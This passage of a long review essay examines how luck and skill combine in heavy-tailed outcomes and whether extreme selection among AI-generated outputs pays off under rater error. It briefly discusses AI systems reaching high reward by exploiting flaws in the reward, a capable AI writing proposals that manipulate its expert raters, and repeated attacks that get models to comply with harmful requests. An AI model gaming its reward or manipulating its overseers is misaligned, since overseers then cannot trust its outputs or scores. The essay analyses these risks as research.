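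Nobody has explained the Swedish result. The Finnish and Swedish data use the same nine-point scale, so coarse measurement is unlikely to explain the difference. Terviö suggests that the two countries may separate wages from capital income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. He could not think of an economic mechanism that would make the countries so different. Because the plateau appears in only one of the three countries, it is weak evidence for a general rule about top earners.

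The Finnish and Norwegian figures do suggest large errors at the bottom of the earnings distribution. If ability and log earnings were jointly normal with a correlation of about 0.38, average ability would be one standard deviation above the median in the top percentile of earners and one standard deviation below it in the bottom percentile. The top percentile matches this, but the bottom percentile is only half a standard deviation below the median. At the very bottom of the Finnish data, average ability even falls from one earnings percentile to the next. Terviö explains that illness or an unrecorded move abroad can reduce recorded earnings to almost nothing at any level of ability. Nothing comparable lifts people of all abilities into the top percentile.

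Pay can also rise across a whole industry without a matching rise in skill. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018) found that wages in finance rose sharply while the measured talent of Swedish finance workers did not improve, either on average or at the top. Someone who earns more because of such a rise is lucky in their choice of industry, and this luck lasts as long as the wage premium does.

### Heavy-tailed outcomes with light-tailed luck

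Incomes, company values and citations all have heavy tails, but the reversion theorem doesn't show that the people at the top were merely lucky. The theorem is about the tail of luck, not the tail of outcomes, and it assumes that skill and luck add up. In many careers they are more likely to multiply. A growing market, for example, adds more to the sales of a good product than to those of a bad one.

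Suppose the outcome is

$$Y=e^{S+L},$$

where $S$ is log skill and $L$ is log luck, and both are independent and standard normal. $Y$ is then lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed. Taking logarithms leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the problem back into normal value with normal noise, so expected log skill is half the log of the outcome, relative to the median, at every level.

| Rank | Outcome, relative to the median | Expected log skill |
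|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 27 | 1.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 79 | 2.19 |
| Top one in a million | 830 | 3.36 |

The top 1% of this population receive 18% of the total, and they are still more skilled than the people below them. Someone whose outcome is 100 times the median typically has ten times the median skill and ten times the median luck.

Even extreme concentration is compatible with this model. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of their total market value. A lognormal distribution gives that share if the logarithm has a standard deviation of about 3. The share would be the same whether skill accounted for all, half or none of the variation in the logarithm. If skill accounts for half, a company that just makes the top 0.5% has an expected log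 skill 1.8 standard deviations above average.

In the multiplicative model, the tail of *log* luck determines how much skill to expect at the top. Suppose log skill is standard normal, but luck multiplies the outcome by a factor with the Pareto tail $t^{-2}$. Log luck is then exponential with rate 2, so by the earlier result for exponential noise, expected log skill levels off at 2. If instead skill has the Pareto distribution and luck is lognormal, expected log luck levels off at 2 and skill accounts for the rest of every extreme success. The distribution of outcomes is the same in both cases, so data on outcomes alone cannot distinguish them.

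The tail of log luck can also affect who enters a profession. *On the Merits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2012) models a profession in which output is effort multiplied by luck, and the workers with the highest output win promotion. A larger reward for promotion attracts more workers, which raises the standard for promotion and lowers everyone's chances. If log luck has an increasing hazard rate, the ablest workers still have the most to gain on balance, so the larger reward attracts talent. If the hazard rate is decreasing, the larger reward drives talent away. Tying promotion more closely to performance attracts the ablest workers in either case.

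### The Q-model of scientific careers

Looking at many works by the same person gives information that a single outcome can't. Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, used this to study citations. In their model, the number of citations that a paper receives in its first ten years is

$$c = Q\,p,$$

where $Q$ belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career, and $p$ is the luck of the particular paper, drawn anew each time from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both are lognormal. The main evidence for fresh luck is that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence.

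Suppose log luck has four times the variance of $\log Q$. A single paper is then weak evidence of its author's $Q$, which accounts for only a fifth of the variance in log citations. If we average log citations over ten papers, $Q$ accounts for 71% of the variance, and over 40 papers, 91%. A scientist in the top 0.1% based on a single paper has an expected $\log Q$ 1.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.8 for a scientist in the top 0.1% based on a ten-paper average.

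Later research supports the separation into a personal factor and luck, but not the assumption that the two stay independent over time. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) applied this separation to film, music and books as well as science. But *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2018) found that a person's biggest successes tend to come close together. The best work can still fall anywhere in a career, because the streak begins at a random time. Ten papers from one streak are therefore weaker evidence of lasting skill than ten papers spread over a career.

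$Q$ may also include lasting luck. If readers cite a famous scientist more for the same work, an early success raises the citations of the scientist's later papers, and the model counts this as part of $Q$. Citations can also be a poor measure of a paper's worth. In an exploratory survey of academics, Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, found that among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management, those with more citations could receive fewer votes for impact. They explain this dip with a model in which mediocre papers reach that level through early luck and strong feedback, while the most-cited papers are again better.

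### Fresh trials and the second best

Repeated performance separates skill from luck only if the luck is new each time. A firm's profits over 20 years are not 20 independent tests of skill if they all depend on one lucky early contract. A better test is whether the firm succeeds with a new product in an unrelated market, or whether a top earner succeeds in a new job where their old reputation and colleagues don't help.

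A fall in performance alone does not show that the best performers lack skill. Boris Groysberg found that star employees do much worse after moving to a new employer. Denrell and colleagues suggest that these stars may have been less skilled than moderately successful people. But if luck were normally distributed, the stars would also do worse after a move, while remaining better than everyone else. Some of their skills may also have depended on the old workplace.

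The two kinds of luck lead to different predictions about how the best performers compare with the second best. In the earlier example of firms with two skill levels, these groups are the top 1% and the next 9%.

| Luck | Skilled among the top 1% | Skilled among the next 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 86% |
| Cauchy | 51% | 58% |

In a fresh trial, the top group should do better if luck is normal and worse if luck is Cauchy. With Cauchy luck, the comparison has to use medians because averages don't converge as the sample grows. The same comparison would detect the reversal in Denrell and Liu's first model, which is caused by feedback rather than a long tail.

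Liu and Tsay make this kind of comparison for 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. On average, acts that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40th and 45th at best. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single. A hit can affect how the next single does, because it brings attention and a marketing budget. But these should help the acts that reached the top 20, so they can't explain why those acts did worse.

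## AI-generated work: whether its true value is heavy-tailed enough for extreme selection to pay

An AI model can produce as many proofs, programs or research plans as someone will pay for, whereas an industry has room for a limited number of firms. A developer can rate the outputs and keep the one with the highest rating. Here $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the rater's error. If $X$ has a much heavier tail than $V$, the expected value of the selected output falls back to the average as selection becomes very strict, and the money spent on extra outputs is wasted. If $V$ has the heavier tail, the best of a million outputs can be worth a hundred times as much as the best of a hundred.

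### When another output pays for itself

Suppose ratings are exact, each output costs \$1 to generate and rate, and the developer can use only the best one. Another output is then worth generating if it raises the expected value of the best by more than \$1. The expected value of the best of $n$ outputs grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ if value is normally distributed, like $\ln n$ if it is exponentially distributed, and like $n^{1/\alpha}$ if it has a power-law tail with exponent $\alpha>1$.

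| Value of one output | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 | Most profitable number of outputs | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, average 0, standard deviation \$1,000 | \$2,510 | \$3,850 | about 300 | 8 |
| Exponential, average \$1,000 | \$5,190 | \$9,790 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Pareto from \$1,000 upwards, exponent 3 | \$6,290 | \$29,200 | about 9,600 | 13 |
| Pareto from \$1,000 upwards, exponent 2 | \$17,700 | \$177,000 | about 785,000 | 20 |

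If value is normally distributed, only about 300 outputs are worth paying for, even with a perfect rater. Normal errors as variable as the value would lower that number to about 220. Extreme selection is profitable only if value is heavy-tailed and the rater's errors don't spoil the selection. If value and errors follow power laws with the same exponent, the gain still grows like $n^{1/\alpha}$, but only part of each high score is real value.

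### Aim for light-tailed errors

When Kwa and Thomas first presented their theorem online, they applied it to a plan to use AI for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In their simplified version, someone draws random documents until a human judge gives one a very high rating. Nobody knows whether the value $V$ of such documents has a heavy tail. Kwa and Thomas therefore recommend making the judge's errors light-tailed, because selection then recovers value whether $V$ has a heavy or a light tail. On this view, a large part of the alignment problem is to build a rater that has light-tailed errors, can judge extremely complicated plans and is not itself dangerous.

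The advice protects against reversion, but it does not make extreme selection worthwhile. If the value of research plans is roughly normal, a rater with light-tailed errors leaves the developer in the first row of the table at best. Light-tailed errors are also hard to confirm, although Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the reward models they tested look light-tailed. One reviewer of the theorem made the more basic objection that an expert may judge ordinary proposals well, but a very capable AI could write a proposal that manipulates the expert. The largest errors would then come from proposals written to produce them rather than from independent noise.

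A commenter later asked Kwa what happens to expected value if value and error are both heavy-tailed. Kwa answered that almost any result is possible if a developer only limits how far a model moves from its original behaviour. If outputs are instead selected by a score threshold and errors are independent of value, selection brings unlimited gains in whichever has the heavier tail and none in the other, unless the tails are very similar. He expected errors to have the heavier tail by default, but not to be independent of value. The result would therefore depend mostly on how good the most overrated outputs are.

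The commenter thought both tails were extremely heavy, about equally so, and concluded that almost any outcome could be justified. Asked why errors should have the heavier tail, Kwa replied that Goodhart's law is very common, and that most things work only because people notice when a measure stops tracking what they care about and improve it. He added that AI systems in training often get very high rewards by exploiting flaws in the reward. He acknowledged that errors might be smaller than value if the reward model is as smart as the model it grades and developers keep updating the reward model.

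Kwa's reasons show that large errors are common, but not that their tail is heavier than that of value. Training favors outputs that exploit flaws in the reward, so it can find errors that would rarely appear in a random sample of outputs. If errors are independent of value, the commenter's conclusion is too pessimistic, because expected value grows without limit even when errors have the heavier tail, as long as the two power-law exponents differ by less than 1. Without independence, the commenter is right that the two tails alone don't determine the outcome.

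### Grades, citations and money

Whether value is heavy-tailed also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose an AI model writes reports whose grades are normally distributed, and each extra standard deviation of grade multiplies what a client will pay by $e$, or about 2.7. The payments are then lognormal, and therefore heavy-tailed, even though the grades are light-tailed and the reports rank in the same order on both. The next table assumes normal rating errors with the same standard deviation as the grades.

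| Share kept | Expected grade, in standard deviations above average | Expected payment, as a multiple of the average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.88 | 5.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.80 | 13 |
| 1 in a million | 3.50 | 26 |

Selecting the top millionth of reports instead of the top hundredth less than doubles the expected grade but multiplies the expected payment by five. Generating that many reports might therefore be much easier to justify for the payment than for the grade.

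Changing the unit doesn't change which reports win, so it can't protect selection from heavy-tailed errors. If the rater's errors on the grade scale follow a power law, the winners' grades eventually return to those of ordinary reports, and in this example their average payment does too. The comparison of tails has to use the scale on which value and error are added together. The unit the developer cares about then determines how much an improvement on that scale is worth.

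### What human work suggests

Much of the evidence on the tail of value comes from human work. In the fields that Daniel and Todd describe as heavy-tailed, the top 1% of people account for anywhere from 4% to more than 80% of the total. For simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, they cite a meta-analysis in which performance is normally distributed and the top 1% account for 3% to 3.7%.

The word "heavy-tailed" alone therefore gives little guidance. In a lognormal distribution, the top 1% accounts for 4% of the total if the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.6, and 80% if it is about 3.2. Both distributions are heavy-tailed by definition, but by this measure the first hardly differs from the work of cooks.

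Several readers of the review objected that such figures measure success rather than the quality of work. One pointed out that a bestselling author and their marketing team may be only slightly better than their rivals, in a market where the winner takes most of the sales. Another doubted that funders should pay for researchers in proportion to their citations, because the second-best researcher's work may be nearly as good. For AI-generated work, the right measure depends on its use. A company that sells the winning output in a winner-take-most market wants sales, but a laboratory that only needs a method that works may do almost as well with a slightly worse one.

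The same discussion includes evidence from a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors who get a bad rating go ahead anyway, so their results are known too. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. The raters could recognise bad ideas. But the figures cover only success or failure, so they don't show whether the raters could pick out the few inventions worth far more than the rest.

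O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argue in *The Best and the Rest* that performance follows a power law. They fitted normal and Pareto distributions to 198 samples of performance, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Their first study counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the five leading journals of each field over nine and a half years. The Pareto distribution fitted better than the normal in all 54 fields. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because employers often instruct supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve.

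This comparison is strong evidence against the normal distribution but weaker evidence for a power law. The researchers had all published at least one article in a leading journal, so the counts start at one. Counts concentrated at their lowest possible value fit a normal curve badly, whatever the shape of their upper tail.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the choice of measures may have created the extreme skew. They list seven conditions for a suitable measure, including that it should reflect behaviour and combine several behaviours. According to Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, their key demonstration sampled only the upper tail of a normal distribution. Of the people more than two standard deviations above average, 73% are between 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above it, 21%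 between 2.5 and 3, and 5% between 3 and 3.5. A histogram of this group looks much like a Pareto distribution, even though the normal distribution has a light tail.

But sampling only the upper tail of a normal distribution can't explain the largest differences. Among people more than two standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% exceed that cut-off by, on average, about six times as much as the median member does. With higher cut-offs, the ratio approaches eight. Daniel and Todd report that among successful bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author. Either the underlying performance has a heavier tail than a normal distribution, or the market magnifies small differences.

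Combining several behaviours makes performance look more normally distributed if each behaviour is light-tailed, but if some are heavy-tailed, one exceptional achievement can still dominate the total.

Neither side measured the value of individual outputs, which a developer needs to know to choose among them. An article count weights every article equally, so it can't show whether one is worth a thousand others.

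### Work that a computer can check

Power laws also appear when AI models make repeated attempts at a set of problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where they come from. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly, because some problems have tiny values of $p$. If the density of $p$ near zero is $C\,p^{b-1}$, the average failure rate for large $k$ is

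$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k f(p)\,dp\;\approx\; C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{b-1}\,dp\;=\;C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues found distributions of this kind when small language models attempted 128 mathematics problems, and when attackers tried to make leading models comply with 159 harmful requests. But one small model, Llama 3 8B, showed no power law because it complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, which left no requests that almost always failed.

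This power law describes how hard the problems are, not how valuable their solutions are. It counts every problem once, whether it is a school exercise or a famous conjecture. The number of attempts a problem needs has a heavy upper tail, which raises the number of attempts needed to produce good outputs without making those outputs more valuable. If $b$ is 0.5, for example, a developer has to quadruple the number of attempts to halve the share of unsolved problems.

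Program search comes closer to measuring value. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists several such systems. In AlphaEvolve, for example, a language model proposes changes to algorithms and code, and a computer scores each new version. A record improvement from such a search is the best of many candidates, so on its own it doesn't show how heavy-tailed the gains are. The scores of all the candidates would show this, if they measure something the developer wants.

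A search of this kind can also make large gains without a heavy tail, because it can build on its best program so far. Suppose each candidate changes a program's speed by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1%. The best of 800 candidates is then about 3.2% faster than the original. If the search instead splits the 800 into 100 rounds of eight, and each round builds on the best candidate from the previous one, the final program is about four times as fast as the original.

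This calculation assumes that later ideas are as good as earlier ones and that the scores are accurate. If a search uses the same flawed benchmark in every round, the errors persist, like the lasting luck of firms, and can accumulate.

### Correct proofs and important theorems

Proof checkers remove most of the error. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted 4,000 problems, and that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They estimate very roughly that the computing cost \$100 to \$1,000 per result. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. An error can still enter when someone translates a problem into Lean, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes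 the check.

However, a correct proof can be worthless if the problem it solves does not matter. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that anyone can generate open problems at will, such as finding the $10^{10^{10}}$th digit of pi, but that the vast majority are not worth attention and good ones are scarce.

Once a computer has removed the incorrect proofs, the benefit of producing more proofs depends only on the tail of value. Leech and colleagues count at least three of OpenAI's results as of the highest theoretical interest. If each of those three is worth more than 123 of the others, together they make up over half of the release's total value. Judging whether they are worth that much requires choosing a unit of value.

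All 372 may have about the same immediate practical value. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of them. He also thinks that anyone who harps on this misunderstands mathematical progress. He expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in these papers, they would find further uses for them, some practical. The tail of that later value could be very different from the tail of immediate practical value.

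Rankings of importance don't show how heavy-tailed value is. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) asks language models which of two problems is more important and combines many of these comparisons into a ranking. OpenAI's release includes 90 of the 500 problems. But the ranking would be the same whether the first problem were worth twice as much as the hundredth or a thousand times as much.

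*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI models, either alone or with mathematicians who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI can therefore produce work of the highest value, at least as mathematicians judge it.

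For these successes, mathematicians knew which problems were important before the models attempted them, so nobody had to generate a million theorems and pick the best one. If a developer can choose valuable problems in advance, selection only has to separate successful attempts from failed ones, and a proof checker does that almost perfectly. Extreme selection on value matters more when nobody knows what an output is worth until it exists.

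### Work that needs a judge

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days and \$3,000 of model usage to write its own paper. The agents completed the engineering without help, but when the original authors reviewed the agents' papers, they rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

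Poor rating was not the main problem in these two cases. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Two papers are far too few to show a tail, though, since one attempt in ten thousand could be excellent even if the average attempt fails. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with stronger models on more papers.

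Conference reviews give some idea of how large human judges' errors are. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that half of the variation in scores was subjective, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If quality and error were both normal, this would be the case of equal variances, in which choosing the top-rated paper achieves 71% of the gain from a perfect judge's choice. But the result describes ordinary disagreements, and the winner among a million AI-written papers would depend on much rarer errors, such as a fabricated result that convinces every reviewer.

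Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested ratings of research ideas against later results. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each for a project on language models. An AI agent had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their projects, and other experts then reviewed the finished work without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores run from 1 to 10.

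| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points, significantly more than the human ones on every measure. One reason is that the first reviewers often assumed a method would work, while the second group could see whether it did. The human ideas had higher final scores, but the difference could be chance because there were so few projects. The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so the gap may be smaller for newer models.

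For someone choosing only among AI ideas, the average drop is harmless, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. The correlation between early and late scores matters more, and Si and colleagues found that it was weak in most cases and moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas. A developer who generated thousands of ideas and kept the one rated most exciting might therefore gain nothing. The average drop does matter when AI ideas compete with human ones, because the early ratings favour the AI ideas.

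Reliable ratings can also be expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, carrying out and reviewing one idea costs about \$2,900, not counting computing. A budget of \$1 million would cover about 345 ideas, or a little over 8 bits of selection. Early reviews are much cheaper (\$50 each in this study, if they cost the same as the later ones), but they can't narrow a long list well if they barely predict the results.

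### The measurements that would settle it

None of these studies measures the tails of both value and noise for the same collection of AI outputs. To find the tail of value, researchers would need thousands of outputs from one model on one kind of task, all valued in the same unit. Scores from 1 to 10 can't show whether one idea is worth a thousand others, because the scale stops at 10, but money, computing time or lives saved could. The Bing study needed 1,466 experiments for a rough estimate of one tail exponent, so the 43 projects that Si and colleagues carried out would be too few even with a better unit.

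Researchers would have to measure the tail of the errors separately. Independent raters could score the same outputs, and the distribution of their disagreements would show how often one of them makes a large error. This would miss errors that all the raters share, so researchers would also have to put some of the outputs into practice. That sample should include many of the highest-rated outputs, where large errors are concentrated, and a random selection of the rest, to show whether errors depend on value.

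Program search is an easy place to start because the computer already scores every candidate. Researchers could keep the failures as well as the record-setting programs and retest a sample on tasks that the search never used. The retest would separate gains that remain, which show the tail of value, from gains that disappear, which show the tail of the errors.
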